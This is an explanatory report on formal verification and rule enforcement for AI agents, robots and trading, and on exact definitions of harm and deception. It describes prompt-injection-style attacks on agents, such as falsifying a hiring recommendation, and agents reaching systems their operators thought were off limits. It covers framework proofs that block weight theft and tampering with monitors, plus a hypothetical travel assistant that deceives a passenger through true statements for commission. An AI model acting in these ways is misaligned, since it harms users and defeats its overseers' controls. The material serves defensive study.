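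To test Sapien, Tiffany and colleagues assumed that an attacker fully controlled the agent and asked whether the policy allowed any sequence of calls that achieved the attacker's goal.

| Share of attacks ruled out | List of permitted tools | Sapien |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo (short tasks) | 83 to 87 per cent | 93 to 95 per cent |
| Toolathlon (long tasks) | 22 to 35 per cent | 62 to 85 per cent |

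On both benchmarks, more than 80 per cent of the remaining attacks were semantic, meaning that no exact check could separate them from legitimate behaviour. In the Toolathlon tests, one attacker's goal was to change a job candidate's rejection to a strong hiring recommendation in a summary of interview feedback. The agent has to write that summary anyway, so the attack differs from the real task only in the summary's content.

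### What share of agent rules can be enforced

Hong, She and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*, examined the safety and security requirements in three benchmarks for specialised agents, such as one that handles airline bookings. They judged that ordinary program checks or other exact methods could enforce 74 per cent of the requirements. Of these, 95 per cent (about 70 per cent of all the requirements) needed only simple checks, mostly on the arguments of a tool call.

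This figure applies to agents with a fixed job and written rules. Hong and colleagues also reviewed 80 benchmarks for agent safety and security, and found that 85 per cent contained no verifiable requirements. One required the agent to refuse anything "unsafe" without defining the word.

They also compared exact checks with switching to a better model. On one customer-service benchmark, replacing GPT-4o with GPT-5 reduced the share of runs that broke a requirement from 52 to 20 per cent. A company that cannot tolerate even one leaked patient database needs an exact check, because only an exact check can make the violation impossible.

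An exact rule can often be written in more than one language. *Runtime Compliance Verification for AI Agents* (2026) wrote one policy in both Python and Rego, a language for policies that auditors can run on stored logs. The two versions gave the same verdicts on all 720 test traces. *VIGIL* (2026) uses a language model to translate written instructions into rules. The model marks an instruction "Unsupported" if the instruction cannot be tied to the available actions and other terms. This at least shows the operator which instructions have no exact check.

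### Proving the software around the AI

The purchasing proof covered a gate of a few lines. Real agents run inside a *framework*, a larger program that passes the model's outputs to tools and returns the results. Moon and Varshney (2026), in *Containment Verification*, apply the same kind of argument to a whole framework. They chose PocketFlow, a deliberately small one, and proved that it blocks forbidden effects whatever the AI outputs. The proof has six steps:

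1. **List the possible actions.** The framework accepts only actions of a fixed type. For the purchasing agent, these might be "read invoice n" and "pay amount a to recipient r". PocketFlow's list has four kinds of action.
2. **Treat the AI as unpredictable.** Moon and Varshney used Dafny, a programming language with a built-in proof checker. They declared the AI as a procedure with no contents that may return any action on the list. Dafny then accepts a proof only if it covers every action the AI could choose.
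3. **State the policy.** The policy is a condition on each step, and it can refer to the state before the step, the action, its external effect and the state afterwards. In PocketFlow, the agent may read files only inside its workspace, call only listed tools, and take only a limited number of steps. If the framework refuses an action, the step has no external effect.
4. **Prove the policy for a simplified model of the framework.** The proof shows that the starting state is acceptable and that every possible step satisfies the policy.
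5. **Connect the simplified model to a detailed one.** Each step of the detailed model must match a step of the simplified model with the same action and a corresponding effect. If the simplified step satisfies the policy, the detailed step must too. The detailed model therefore inherits the guarantee.
6. **Produce the working program.** Dafny checks the proofs and translates the verified code into Python.

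None of these steps refers to the AI's training, goals or abilities, so the proof would still hold if the company replaced the model with a far more capable one.

However, the proof assumes complete mediation, which Moon and Varshney call *effect exclusivity*. The proof doesn't cover faults in the operating system, the hardware or Python itself, so Moon and Varshney also recommend running the agent in a *sandbox*, a restricted environment that limits what a program can reach. Complete mediation has to be checked in every deployment, because in 2026 agents reached external systems that their operators believed they couldn't access. Tiffany and colleagues list attacks on external infrastructure among the harmful actions agents have already taken.

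Moon and Varshney place these failures within the scope of the method:

- unauthorised network connections;
- theft of the model's weights (the numbers that define it) or of private data it is using;
- irreversible financial actions;
- destructive changes to files and databases;
- tampering with systems that monitor or train the AI.

Each requires the agent to do something outside the framework, so the framework has a chance to block it. They exclude truthfulness, non-deception and non-manipulation, because judging these would require working out what the AI's output means.

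Even within its scope, the framework blocks only what the policy forbids. It would allow payment of the false toner invoice, because that payment is within the rules. It could also allow a secret to be sent to a permitted address if the policy checks the address but not the text.

The guarantee depends as much on the list of actions as on the proof. If the list includes "run any command", the framework can no longer distinguish safe actions from dangerous ones, and Moon and Varshney accept that the guarantee then covers little. A longer list of narrow actions avoids this problem but makes the proof longer. PocketFlow has four kinds of action, so it does not show how well the method would work for a framework with dozens.

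The proof can also succeed for the wrong reason. Moon and Varshney used language models to write much of the specification, and in one trial the model left a state field empty. The safety condition about that field was then true only because it had nothing to apply to. The specification passed all three of their quality checks, and Dafny accepted the proof. Similarly, "every payment in the log went to an approved recipient" is true of a gate that never writes to its log.

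### Credit limits and spoofing

Financial markets offer a similar contrast between a spending limit and a judgement about honesty. Rule 15c3-5 of the US Securities and Exchange Commission requires brokers that trade directly on an exchange, or give customers access to one, to have controls that block orders exceeding preset credit or capital limits before the orders reach the market.

Suppose a customer has a limit of $1,000,000, has already bought $700,000 of shares and has open orders worth another $200,000. The customer then orders 2,000 shares at up to $75 each, or $150,000. The broker's software includes the open orders because they could all go through, gets a total of $1,050,000 and rejects the new order. This check is simple arithmetic and does not depend on why the customer wants the shares, but the broker must first choose a suitable limit and estimate the cost of any order that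 has no maximum price.

US law on futures trading also bans *spoofing*, which is placing an order intending to cancel it before anyone accepts it. A trader who wants to buy cheaply might first place large orders to sell. Other traders see what looks like heavy selling and lower their prices. The spoofer buys at the lower price and cancels the sell orders.

Cancelling an order is normally legal. Suppose two traders each offer 500 contracts for sale and cancel two seconds later. One meant to sell but changed her mind when news arrived, and the other, a spoofer, never meant to sell. Their trading logs could be identical, so no formula that uses only those logs can identify the spoofer.

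An exchange can use a proxy for spoofing, such as flagging anyone who cancels more than 95 per cent of their large orders within a second. This would catch some spoofers, but also honest traders who constantly update their prices. A spoofer who knew the threshold could cancel slightly fewer orders or wait slightly longer. The exchange could instead require every order to stay open for at least a second. Software can enforce that exactly, but a spoofer could wait out the second, and honest traders would have to leave outdated prices in the market.

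Investigators can look for evidence of intent outside the log, such as in a trader's messages. If the trader used an ordinary program, investigators can also search its code for an instruction to cancel large orders whenever someone is about to accept them. If a neural network chose the orders, it may contain no such instruction.

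## Turning written rules into formal ones and checking the result

Engineers rarely receive requirements as formulas. They receive sentences such as "The robot shall perform corrective action in a timely manner", and someone has to translate them. The translation usually takes five steps:

1. Split the sentence into separate obligations.
2. Name the predicates that each obligation refers to.
3. Fix the timing, for example whether the response must come at once, within a time limit or before some other event.
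4. Choose numbers for words such as "timely" and "close".
5. Test the formula on cases and compare its verdicts with what people meant.

Suppose a care home requires a robot to "stop promptly and call a carer if the user is in difficulty". Engineers might define "in difficulty" as the user saying "stop" or pulling against the robot with more than 20 newtons, and allow half a second for stopping and 30 seconds for calling. Then they try some cases. A user who pulls her arm away to scratch her nose causes a needless stop and call. A user who faints neither speaks nor pulls, so the robot carries on. The engineers have to redefine "in difficulty", although their logic was correct.

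### A robot that helps people dress

Chakraborty, Rafiq and colleagues (2026), in *Plenty to FRET About*, translated a full set of requirements for a robot that helps people dress. The robot identifies a garment, prepares it, approaches the user and helps the user's arm into it. Earlier work had listed the hazards, including user errors and robot faults, and derived 146 requirements in English from them.

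Two researchers rewrote these requirements for FRET, the NASA tool that turns restricted English into temporal logic. An expert on robot-assisted dressing and an expert on FRET checked every result. The work took 10 weeks. Discussion with the dressing expert took about 10 hours of that time, or roughly four minutes per requirement.

All 146 requirements received a formal version, but the set contained only 117 different formulas. Some sentences produced several formulas, and some formulas covered several sentences. For the hazard of a user blocking the robot's path, the original text recommended keeping track of where the user is, giving a warning at a set boundary "and/or" having a way to stop in an emergency. The team split this into three requirements:

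- If a collision with the user is possible, the robot pauses and reminds the user to keep still.
- If the user moves outside the robot's operating range, the robot alerts the user.
- If the robot detects a risk of collision, it makes an emergency stop.

An emergency stop alone could have satisfied the original "and/or", but a robot that must meet the whole formal set has to do all three. That may well be safer, but it is a different requirement.

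The rule about pausing was identical to one derived from another hazard, at a different stage of dressing. Chakraborty and colleagues counted the formula once but kept its links to both hazards. Without those links, an engineer might remove the rule when one hazard no longer applied and leave the other uncovered.

Merging requirements can also hide a difference in meaning. One requirement was that the robot listen for the user's speech while giving audio feedback. Another was that it stop the feedback when the user speaks. Both became the same formula: if the robot detects speech during audio feedback, it stops the feedback. A robot that switched off its microphone during feedback would satisfy this formula because it would never detect speech, even if the user were shouting at it to stop.

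### Timing words and numbers

English requirements often leave out the timing. In the dressing set, 44 of the 117 formulas use "immediately", 38 use "before", and ten use "within" with a time limit. Three use "eventually", and FRET treats four more the same way because they state no timing. No finite log can show that the robot has broken an "eventually" rule unless the rule applies only during a phase that ends.

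The word "immediately" also needs care. One formula requires the robot to stop moving immediately if it loses track of the user, which means it must already be stopped in the same step of the trace. A real arm takes time to stop, so the rule can hold only if a step is long enough to include the braking. Chakraborty and colleagues note that the formula does not by itself show that the physical robot responds instantly.

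"Timely" became "within 5 ticks" in one requirement and "within 30 seconds" in others. A tick is one step of the system's clock, so "within 5 ticks" doesn't set a fixed physical time limit until someone also specifies the clock's rate. The limit is half a second at ten ticks per second, but five seconds at one tick per second.

"A high level of accuracy" became a probability of at least 0.9 that the robot detects a potential collision. If a robot only just meets this requirement and its misses are independent, it has about a 41 per cent chance of missing at least one of five potential collisions. People might accept that if the worst result is a soft bump on the shoulder, but not if the gripper could hit an eye. Everyone could agree to the English phrase without discussing whether this risk was acceptable.

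The dressing expert supplied these numbers from experience of laboratory experiments with people and robots. That experience is a reasonable source for a first value, but it is weaker evidence than the pain measurements behind the contact limits for industrial robots. Chakraborty and colleagues say that FRET can show that a number is missing but not what it should be.

### What full coverage means

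All 146 requirements have a formal version, but the formulas refer to the world through named symbols, and naming a symbol does not define it. One rule says, in effect, "Whenever there is a potential collision between robot and user, the robot detects it with probability at least 0.9." FRET treats "potential collision" only as a label that is true or false at each step, so the logic would be the same if the label were "p".

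Suppose an engineer defines a potential collision as the robot coming within 10 cm of the user. A robot that pulls a sleeve over someone's arm is nearly always that close, so it would have to pause for most of the task. Another engineer might define it as a predicted contact above a certain force within the next half second. That robot could finish dressing the user, but its safety would depend on how well it predicts force. Both robots would satisfy the same formula but behave very differently.

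In some cases, a single symbol stands for almost the whole requirement. The robot may complete the dressing task only after "correct dressing performed" becomes true, but the formula does not define whether a twisted sleeve counts as correct. Another requirement was for a two-stage check, using several sensors and a question to the user, before the robot confirms that it has found a garment. The formal version requires only that "internal validation passed" be true first, so the two stages and the question apply only if the person who defines that symbol includes them.

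Jackson's designations, the written rules for recognising what a term stands for, are missing here. Chakraborty and colleagues ran into the same problem with the words "valid", "accurate", "correct" and "safe". They found in discussion that the words differed slightly in meaning and that some depended on others, so that a correct value also had to be valid and accurate. FRET has no way to state such relationships, so an analysis could treat a value as both correct and invalid.

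Even without definitions, the formulas show which event calls for which response and in what order, and they give engineers a list of symbols to define. But "formalised" means much less here than it did for the infusion pump. Kim and colleagues set aside vague requirements and verified 20 out of 97 on a model, while the dressing team gave vague requirements a symbol and counted them as formalised. The two percentages therefore cannot show that dressing is easier to specify than drug delivery. How well a formula can be checked depends on its symbols, so someone deciding which requirements can carry a guarantee should apply the five questions about measurement, thresholds and so on to each symbol.

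### Rules that cannot all hold at once

A set of requirements is *realisable* if some system could satisfy all of them together. FRET can test this before anyone builds the system, and in the dressing set it found a conflict between rules that look sensible separately:

- If a command is ambiguous or risky, the robot must confirm it immediately.
- If a spoken command is incomplete, the robot must use several modalities, or channels of communication, before it confirms the command.

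If a command is both ambiguous and incomplete, the robot would have to confirm it at once and also do something else first. A rule about background noise caused the same conflict. Someone reading a list of 146 English sentences could easily miss such conflicts.

Chakraborty and colleagues proposed changing the first rule so that the robot must use several modalities before confirming an ambiguous or risky command. They repeated the check but do not report its outcome, and they say they cannot establish whether the change removed every conflict. The new rule also no longer requires the robot to confirm such a command. In FRET, "A before B" does not require B ever to happen, so a robot that never confirms a risky command still satisfies the rule. Other rules derived from the same hazard require validation before execution and forbid unsafe commands. Those may be enough without the lost requirement,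 but an engineer would have to check.

In four of the six categories of requirements, the test also found errors at the first moment of a run, caused by requirements that did not fully define how the robot starts. For example, if validation must come before the robot confirms a garment, the rule fails in any run that begins with the garment already confirmed. People tend to take the starting conditions for granted, but the checking program checks every start that the requirements allow.

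The test had several gaps. The checking program ran out of time on some groups of rules and crashed on one. It also checked each category separately, so it could not find conflicts between, say, a safety rule and a rule about the robot's authority. And it ignored probabilities, treating "with probability above 0.9" as "always". This is cautious, because a robot that always obeys a rule also meets the 0.9 threshold, but the program can then report conflicts that the original, weaker rules do not have.

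### Details missing from an engine controller

In *FRETting about Requirements*, Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues (2021) formalised the requirements for an aircraft engine controller. An aerospace company supplied 14 one-sentence requirements and 20 outline test cases, and its scientists met the researchers for an hour every month for 10 months. The researchers wrote one formula for each requirement and then added 28 that were more detailed, making 42 in total.

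One requirement read, "Under sensor faults, while tracking pilot commands, control objectives shall be satisfied". In the first formula, each phrase became an undefined symbol, as in the dressing study. The team then used the test cases and the meetings to find out what the phrases meant.

| Phrase | Meaning in the detailed formulas |
|---|---|
| Sensor faults | A sensor reads more than R above or below its nominal value, or gives no reading |
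| Tracking pilot commands | The pilot's input sets the thrust to V2 while the engine is delivering V1 |
| Control objectives | Settling time, overshoot and steady-state error each stay within a maximum |

Settling time is how long the engine takes to settle after a change, overshoot is how far it goes past the target, and steady-state error is the gap that remains. The English text had listed these objectives after "e.g.", which suggested that there were others, but the company's scientists explained that there were none. The meetings also revealed that the rule applies from when the gap between the reference and measured values exceeds one bound until it falls below another, a condition the text had left out.

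Translation introduced a timing problem. None of the first 14 formulas specified timing, so FRET applied its default, "eventually", to all of them. Several of the sentences concern operating limits, such as the maximum speed of the engine's shaft. A controller that lets the shaft run too fast and later brings it back under the limit satisfies "eventually", but by then the engine may have failed. All 28 detailed formulas used an "until" clause instead.

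The requirement that the controller "appropriately switch" between normal operation and a mode that prevents the engine from stalling was also made more precise. The first formula required only that the controller change to one mode or the other, so even a switch at the wrong moment would satisfy it. The detailed version links the switch to the difference between the set and measured speeds of one of the engine's compressors.

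Even the detailed formulas leave R and the other bounds as letters, so someone has to supply the numbers before a monitor can use them. The definition of a sensor fault also differs from one of the test cases it came from. The test case describes a sensor that is *at most* R per cent from its nominal value, but the formula applies when the sensor is *more* than R per cent away. If R were 5 per cent, a sensor that was 3 per cent off would fall under only the test case, and one that was 40 per cent off would fall under only the formula. Elsewhere, Farrell and colleagues describe a faulty sensor as one that deviates "too far", which fits the formula, so the test case may be the one that is loosely worded. Even so, anyone who used it to check the formula would be testing the wrong situations.

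The 28 additions brought most of the engine requirements closer to something a computer can evaluate. Much of the added detail came from conversation and was not in any document. Farrell and colleagues report that they had originally misunderstood some of the text, and the company commented that FRET "forces you to think about the actual meaning" of the requirements.

### One speed limit, 52 programs

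Programmers can turn the same rule into very different programs, even when the rule is a speed limit, which sets an agreed number for a quantity that a sensor can measure. Lisa Shay, Woodrow Hartzog and two colleagues tested this in an experiment presented in 2013. The Oxford Uehiro Centre's *Strict-ish liability?* describes how they recorded a car's speed during an hour-long commute and asked 52 programmers, working separately, to write software that would count the violations and issue mock tickets. The results for the same journey ranged from no tickets to a ticket for every speed reading above the limit.

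Suppose, for example, that the limit is 50 km/h and a sensor records the speed once a second. The car spends 40 seconds at 52 km/h. Several minutes later it spends 20 seconds at 57 km/h, drops to 49 km/h for two seconds, and then spends another 10 seconds at 57 km/h.

| Rule for issuing tickets | Tickets |
|---|---|
| One for each reading above the limit | 70 |
| One for each unbroken stretch above the limit | 3 |
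| The same, but ignoring dips shorter than 5 seconds | 2 |
| One for each stretch more than 5 km/h above the limit, ignoring short dips | 1 |
| One for each stretch more than 10 km/h above the limit | 0 |

Every rule in the table is exact enough for a computer to apply without error, but the 50 km/h limit does not determine which one is right. Traffic law could leave this open because a police officer with a speed gun measures a car's speed at only a few moments of a journey and can overlook a small excess. The recorded car sometimes exceeded the limit on hills even with its cruise control set to the limit, which is a good reason to allow some tolerance.

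Robohub's *We Robot Conference* (2013) reports that the programmers had to choose between the letter of the law, which punishes every violation, and its intent, which tolerates minor ones. The researchers later asked the programmers whether they would want to drive on roads policed by their own programs. All said no except one, who said she would if she could build in a secret exception for herself.

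The experiment is weaker evidence against formal speed limits than the range of tickets suggests, because a guarantee for a self-driving car depends only on whether each trace breaks the limit, not on how many offences it contains. Under each of the first four rules in the table, the driver broke the limit. The tolerance does matter, because it affects whether a trace counts as a violation. An engineer should therefore write something like "the car's speed, averaged over one second, never exceeds 52 km/h", and whoever is responsible for the rule should approve the extra 2 km/h. The researchers similarly warned against leaving such choices to outside programmers with no authority to make rules.

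Hartzog, Conti and colleagues (2015), in *Inefficiently Automated Law Enforcement*, argue that automating enforcement requires people to make every decision about context in advance. An officer can let off a driver who is rushing an injured child to hospital, but a program can do so only if someone anticipated the case. They concede that automation applies the law more consistently and can reduce biased enforcement. They propose that a government that automates one part of the process, such as detecting offences, should preserve human judgement in another, such as deciding guilt.

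Designers of AI systems can follow this advice by sending doubtful cases to a person instead of blocking them. This gives up part of the guarantee, as with the soft limits on infusion pumps, where staff overrode more than 90 per cent of the alerts. A runtime monitor that blocks an action also goes further than a ticket, because a driver can appeal against a ticket, but an appeal comes too late for someone who urgently needed the blocked action. At the 2013 conference, Hartzog called perfect prevention even more problematic than perfect enforcement. His concern applies strongly to rules with many legitimate exceptions and hardly at all to a rule such as "the agent never deletes the backups".

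### Errors that the translators did not notice

The programmers in the speed-limit experiment had no legal training. Escher, Bilik and colleagues (2024), in *Code-ifying the Law*, tested whether adding legal expertise helps. Fifteen teams each worked from an extract of US bankruptcy law that contained both definite and vague provisions, and built a tool that asks people about their circumstances and tells them how the law applies. Nine teams had only one or two computer scientists, and the other six paired a computer scientist with an upper-level law student.

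Even in the teams with a legal expert, most of the tools gave wrong advice and made the law seem stricter than it is. The participants did not notice the errors, and the computer scientists were especially overconfident in their tools. Escher and colleagues blame a difference in training. Computer scientists learn to reason within a fixed set of rules, while lawyers also learn to consider a law's purpose and circumstances, and the pairs had no good way to combine the two approaches.

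The participants were students who worked on the task briefly, so an experienced team might do better. But similar errors have occurred in real systems. Escher and colleagues mention a Colorado benefits system that asked applicants for food assistance whether they were "beggars". Someone had added this predicate during the translation, and the word appeared nowhere in the law or the official guidance.

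The dressing and engine teams took much more care, working for weeks or months and having experts review their formulas. But their main evidence that the formulas captured the intended meaning was that the people who helped write them agreed they did. The bankruptcy study shows that such people can be confident and wrong. It would be more convincing if experts who took no part in the translation first judged a set of cases, and the formulas then gave the same verdicts.

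### Whether people can check a formal rule

Reviewers can do this work only if they understand what a formula allows. *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic* (Siu et al., 2023) asked 62 people to judge formal rules for an agent in a simple game, and on average they were right 45 per cent of the time. In a 2024 follow-up, accuracy was 65 per cent, but the different ways of teaching the participants made no significant difference, so the rise is not evidence that better teaching works.

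We can't infer from a game the error rate of engineers who know their system well and can spend weeks on its requirements. But real specifications are also longer, and mistakes in them matter more. The experiments are still evidence against the common assumption that a rule written in exact symbols is easy to check. If people struggle with the rules of a small game, a company should not rely on one manager's approval of a specification written in temporal logic.

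Concrete cases are often easier to judge than formulas. Someone who can't read logic can still see that the infusion pump's background flow gave the simulated patient too much painkiller.

Testing a formula on specific cases can also show that it is exact but too weak. Farrell and colleagues describe a robot arm that grasps used rocket stages in space. One requirement is that the position of the spacecraft must never equal the position of its target. If "position" means a single point, such as the centre of each object, the two could crash without the points coinciding. An engineer who tried the formula on a simulated crash would see that it needs a minimum distance. The same paper describes a rover whose battery must stay above zero at all times. A rover that stops 200 metres from its charger with 1 per cent left has not yet broken this rule, but it may no longer have enough charge to get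 back.

The test cases should include some that the formula ought to reject. A team might write ten traces that everyone agrees are acceptable and ten that everyone agrees are not, then run the checker on all 20. If the checker accepts a bad trace, the rule is too weak, and if it rejects a good one, the rule is too strict. Twenty cases can't show that a formula is right, but they take little effort to write and can catch mistakes such as a missing time limit. The speed-limit experiment suggests another check, in which two people formalise the same sentence separately and run both versions on the same recorded data. If the versions disagree on a trace, the sentence has left a question open, and the team can take that trace to whoever owns the requirement.

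These checks matter more when a language model writes the specification, because the model can produce formulas faster than people can read them. A proof checker will not catch a formula that is exact but means the wrong thing. In Moon and Varshney's trial, the proof checker accepted an empty state field that a single bad trace could have exposed. For a rule that the agent may read only files inside its workspace, the test would be a run in which the agent reads a file outside it. If the specification accepts this run or cannot describe it, it does not contain the rule that people think they have proved.

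## Harm, deception and manipulation

Researchers have written exact definitions of harm and deception, and have broken manipulation down into parts that they can try to measure. But each definition can be applied only after someone supplies facts or judgements, such as what would have happened otherwise, what the person could reasonably expect, or what the AI system believed, so a guarantee based on one of these definitions is only as reliable as those inputs.

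### Harm in one treatment decision

*Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) explains its definition of harm with a disease that kills half of all untreated patients. A doctor can choose between two drugs. The gentle drug cures 60 per cent of patients and has no effect on the rest, half of whom survive anyway. The risky drug cures 80 per cent and kills the other 20 per cent. With either drug, 80 per cent of patients survive, but doctors systematically favour the gentle one because it never kills a patient who would have lived without it.

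The definition compares what happened to a person with what would have happened under a *default action*, which here is to give no drug. It also uses a *utility*, a number for how good an outcome is for the person. The harm is the expected value of

max(0, utility under the default action − actual utility).

If survival has utility 1 and death has utility 0, the expected harm is the probability that a patient dies after treatment but would have lived without it. Half of all patients would have lived untreated, and the risky drug kills a fifth of that half, so its expected harm is 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1.

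| Share of all patients | Gentle drug | Risky drug |
|---|---|---|
| Survive | 80% | 80% |
| Live, but would have died untreated | 30% | 40% |
| Die, but would have lived untreated | 0% | 10% |

A program that maximises survival rates the two drugs equally. Richens and colleagues propose subtracting a multiple of the expected harm from the expected utility. With a multiple of 1, the gentle drug scores 0.8 and the risky drug 0.7. They also tested this on a statistical model of the drug aripiprazole. Compared with the dose that relieved symptoms most, a slightly lower dose reduced expected harm by 90 per cent and the treatment's effect by 2 per cent.

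A clinical trial cannot measure this kind of harm directly, because nobody can both treat and not treat the same patient. A trial of either drug would show 50 per cent survival without treatment and 80 per cent with it. Those figures fit any rate of harm from 0 per cent, if everyone who died on the drug would have died anyway, to 20 per cent, if they would all have lived without it. Only a causal model, which describes how the drug and the disease produce their effects, can distinguish the two drugs.

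### Choosing the default and the alternatives

Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, use a default utility instead of a default action. In their definition, an action harms a person if two conditions hold:

- The person's actual utility is below the default utility.
- The action, rather than some alternative, caused this outcome rather than a better one.

The harm is *strict* if, in addition, the alternative would not have led to something even worse.

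"Caused" has a technical meaning here, which matters if the risky drug kills a patient on Monday who would have died of the disease on Friday. Under the simple version of Richens and colleagues' definition, the drug does no harm, because the patient would have died either way. They offer a more general version for such cases. Beckers and colleagues' test for causation allows some facts to be held as they actually were, including the fact that the disease did not kill this patient. If that fact is held fixed and the drug is removed, the patient lives, so the drug caused the death. If the default is survival, the drug harmed all of the 20 per cent who died on it, not just the 10 per cent who would otherwise have recovered.

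If people instead take death to be the default for patients with this disease, no outcome is worse than the default and the drug harmed nobody. Beckers and colleagues give no general method for choosing a default, which they regard as an advantage because it shows what people disagree about. For example, people who dispute whether euthanasia harms a patient in great pain may be assuming different defaults. A customer who leaves no tip harms the waiter if the default is an American waiter's usual income, but not in a country where waiters expect no tip.

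The default action matters just as much in Richens and colleagues' version. Compared with no treatment, the gentle drug's expected harm is zero. But if a hospital normally gives the risky drug, switching to the gentle one has an expected harm of 0.16, assuming the two drugs' effects are independent, because 16% of patients would die on the gentle drug but would have lived on the risky one.

The causal model must also list the alternatives. In another of Beckers and colleagues' examples, a self-driving car is on course to hit a stationary car in 8 seconds. Its handover procedure gives the driver, Bob, 10 seconds to react, so the car steers into the safety fence without warning him. Bob's injury has a utility of 0.5, while hitting the stationary car would have had a utility of 0. The manufacturer lists two options, the fence or doing nothing, and concludes that the car harmed Bob but not strictly.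 Bob adds the option of warning him and claims that he would have steered around the obstacle unhurt. With that option in the model, the harm is strict. Bob and the manufacturer use the same formula but disagree about whether he would have avoided the obstacle and whether the car should have had the option of warning him.

Beckers and colleagues point out that, under Richens and colleagues' definition, a doctor who takes the default action can never cause harm, even if the standard medicine triggers a rare and terrible allergic reaction. Richens and colleagues reply that Beckers and colleagues' definition attributes harm to some harmless actions and is too hard to compute except in small models.

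A later reply to Richens and colleagues with a similar title, *Counterfactual Harm* (2025), shows that their kind of definition can also rank treatments in a circle. Suppose doctors measure harm by the share of patients who do worse after a switch, and there are three equally large groups of patients:

- The first group does best on drug A, then B, then C.
- The second does best on B, then C, then A.
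- The third does best on C, then A, then B.

Switching everyone from A to B makes two-thirds of patients worse off. So does switching everyone from B to C, or from C to A. By this measure, each drug is therefore more harmful than one of the others, so none is the least harmful.

A hospital could still use such a definition for a narrow guarantee, such as that a program never recommends a drug whose expected harm, compared with no treatment, exceeds 1 per cent. Given an agreed causal model, a checker would reject the risky drug and accept the gentle one. There is no comparable causal model for a general-purpose chatbot. If a user asks whether to leave her husband, nobody can calculate how her life would have gone without the chatbot's answer, or agree on which default to compare the answer with.

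### Whether harm can be specified completely

Young (2025) argues in *What is Harm?* that no specification can capture harm completely. Let O be the correct verdict on each case, harmful or not, and let I be the information in the specification. The *entropy* H(O) measures how uncertain the verdict is without the specification, and the *mutual information* I(O; I) measures how much of that uncertainty the specification removes. Young's central claim is that I(O; I) < H(O), so some uncertainty always remains.

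Young's proof is only a sketch. Young argues that harm must contain information the specification lacks because harm is external to the specification. This does not follow, since a notebook can record a thermometer's reading exactly even though the temperature outside is external to the notebook. The proof needs the further premise that no finite set of rules settles every question about harm. The disputes over defaults make that premise plausible, but Young assumes it without proving it. Young also presents the weaker claim that I(O; I) is at most H(O) as something an experiment could refute. No experiment could refute it, because the mutual information between two quantities never exceeds the entropy of either.

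Even if Young's conclusion is right, it rules out only a specification that sorts every case correctly. A guarantee can rely on a rule that is sufficient for safety but not necessary, such as the conservative rules that reject some safe programs. Suppose a machine has 1,000 equally likely actions, of which 100 are harmful:

| | Cautious rule | Leaky rule |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful actions blocked | 100 | 99 |
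| Harmless actions blocked | 200 | 0 |
| Harmful actions allowed | 0 | 1 |
| I(O; I) divided by H(O) | 0.41 | 0.98 |

Young calls the ratio in the last row the *safety-capability ratio* and treats a low value as a sign of danger. The leaky rule scores far better on this measure, but only the cautious rule prevents all harm. The ratio counts both needless refusals and harmful actions as errors, so it measures how well a rule matches the correct verdicts, not how safe the rule is.

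However, someone has to show that the cautious rule blocks every harmful action. Reviewers may be able to do this for a machine with a short list of physical actions, but any sentence from a chatbot might hurt someone in some situation. Young suggests that physical harms may be easier to specify than psychological ones, and accepts that verification can reduce uncertainty about harm.

In some situations, no rule can guarantee that nobody is harmed. Under Beckers and colleagues' definition, failing to act can count as causing harm. In Young's example, an AI system in an emergency ward can treat either five patients with moderate injuries or one with severe injuries. If each patient's default is to receive treatment, every option harms someone, including doing nothing. The hospital can specify an order of priority, but the system could not satisfy a ban on harm.

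### A true answer that deceives

Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023), in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, work with a formal definition that Ward had developed with three other researchers. It applies to a game in which a signaller S acts and a target T responds. S deceives T about a proposition φ if three conditions hold:

- S intentionally causes T's decision.
- T has a false belief about φ.
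- S does not believe φ.

The definition treats beliefs and intentions as patterns of behaviour, so it implies nothing about consciousness. An agent *believes* φ if it acts as though it had observed that φ is true, and would have acted differently if it had observed that φ is false. It *intends* an outcome if it would have been willing to choose another policy had that outcome been guaranteed anyway.

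In one of their games, the signaller is strong nine times out of ten and otherwise weak, and only the signaller knows which. The signaller defends or retreats, and the target then decides whether to attack. The target wants to attack only a weak signaller. The signaller earns 2 points for avoiding an attack, plus 1 point for defending if strong or retreating if weak. It does best by always defending, and the target does best by not attacking anyone who defends.

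Defending is deception when the signaller is weak. The target acts as though the signaller were strong, but would have attacked if it had observed that the signaller was weak. If the target were certain not to attack, the weak signaller would retreat and score 3 points instead of 2, so it defends to prevent an attack. The signaller also does not believe that it is strong, because it would defend whatever its type.

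The definition also covers deception by true statements. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, give the example of someone who discourages you from boarding a plane by telling you about real crashes. Suppose a travel assistant earns commission on rail tickets. A passenger asks whether a flight is safe, and the assistant truthfully replies that two airliners crashed last month. The passenger takes the train. Let φ be the false proposition "This flight is unusually dangerous". To find out whether the assistant deceived the passenger, one would have to establish the following:

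- The passenger acted as though φ were true, and would have flown after learning that it was false.
- The assistant does not act as though φ were true in its other decisions. For example, it books the same flight without comment when it earns equal commission on both tickets.
- If the passenger had been certain to take the train anyway, the assistant would have been willing to give a plainer answer, such as the airline's accident rate.

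If all of this is true, the assistant deceived the passenger without stating anything false. Another assistant might give the same reply because it had just retrieved the news, with no interest in what the passenger chose. The two conversations would be identical, so a monitor that reads only conversations cannot apply the definition, just as a regulator cannot identify a spoofer from trading logs alone.

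Developers can rerun the system with changed inputs, which investigators of human traders cannot do with a person. They could remove the commission or tell the assistant that the passenger has already bought a train ticket. The result still depends on which honest answer they choose for comparison, and a model may behave differently if it detects the test. The passenger's belief is harder to test because nobody can return the passenger to the same starting state and repeat the conversation with changes.

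In a small game, a program can use the definition to guarantee that a policy is not deceptive. Sahbane and colleagues wrote one that checks whether a policy is deceptive in any possible situation. They used it as a *shield* during training, accepting a better-performing policy only if it passed the check. In both of their games, the agent learned the best honest policy. A cruder method, which trains the agent as if it could not influence the target, also prevented deception. But in the second game the agent could earn points only by influencing the target, so with this method it learned nothing useful.

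That second game has only six possible situations. A conversation that depends on 20 yes-or-no facts has more than a million, and real conversations depend on far more facts. Sahbane and colleagues warn that their exhaustive check may become infeasible for realistic problems. Their games also last a single step, and the target's policy is fixed and known.

### Four dimensions of manipulation

Manipulation has no agreed formal definition. Carroll and colleagues treat deception as a special case of it, because a person can manipulate someone without creating a false belief. They describe manipulation by AI systems along four dimensions, which the table compares with Article 5(1)(a) of the EU's AI Act.

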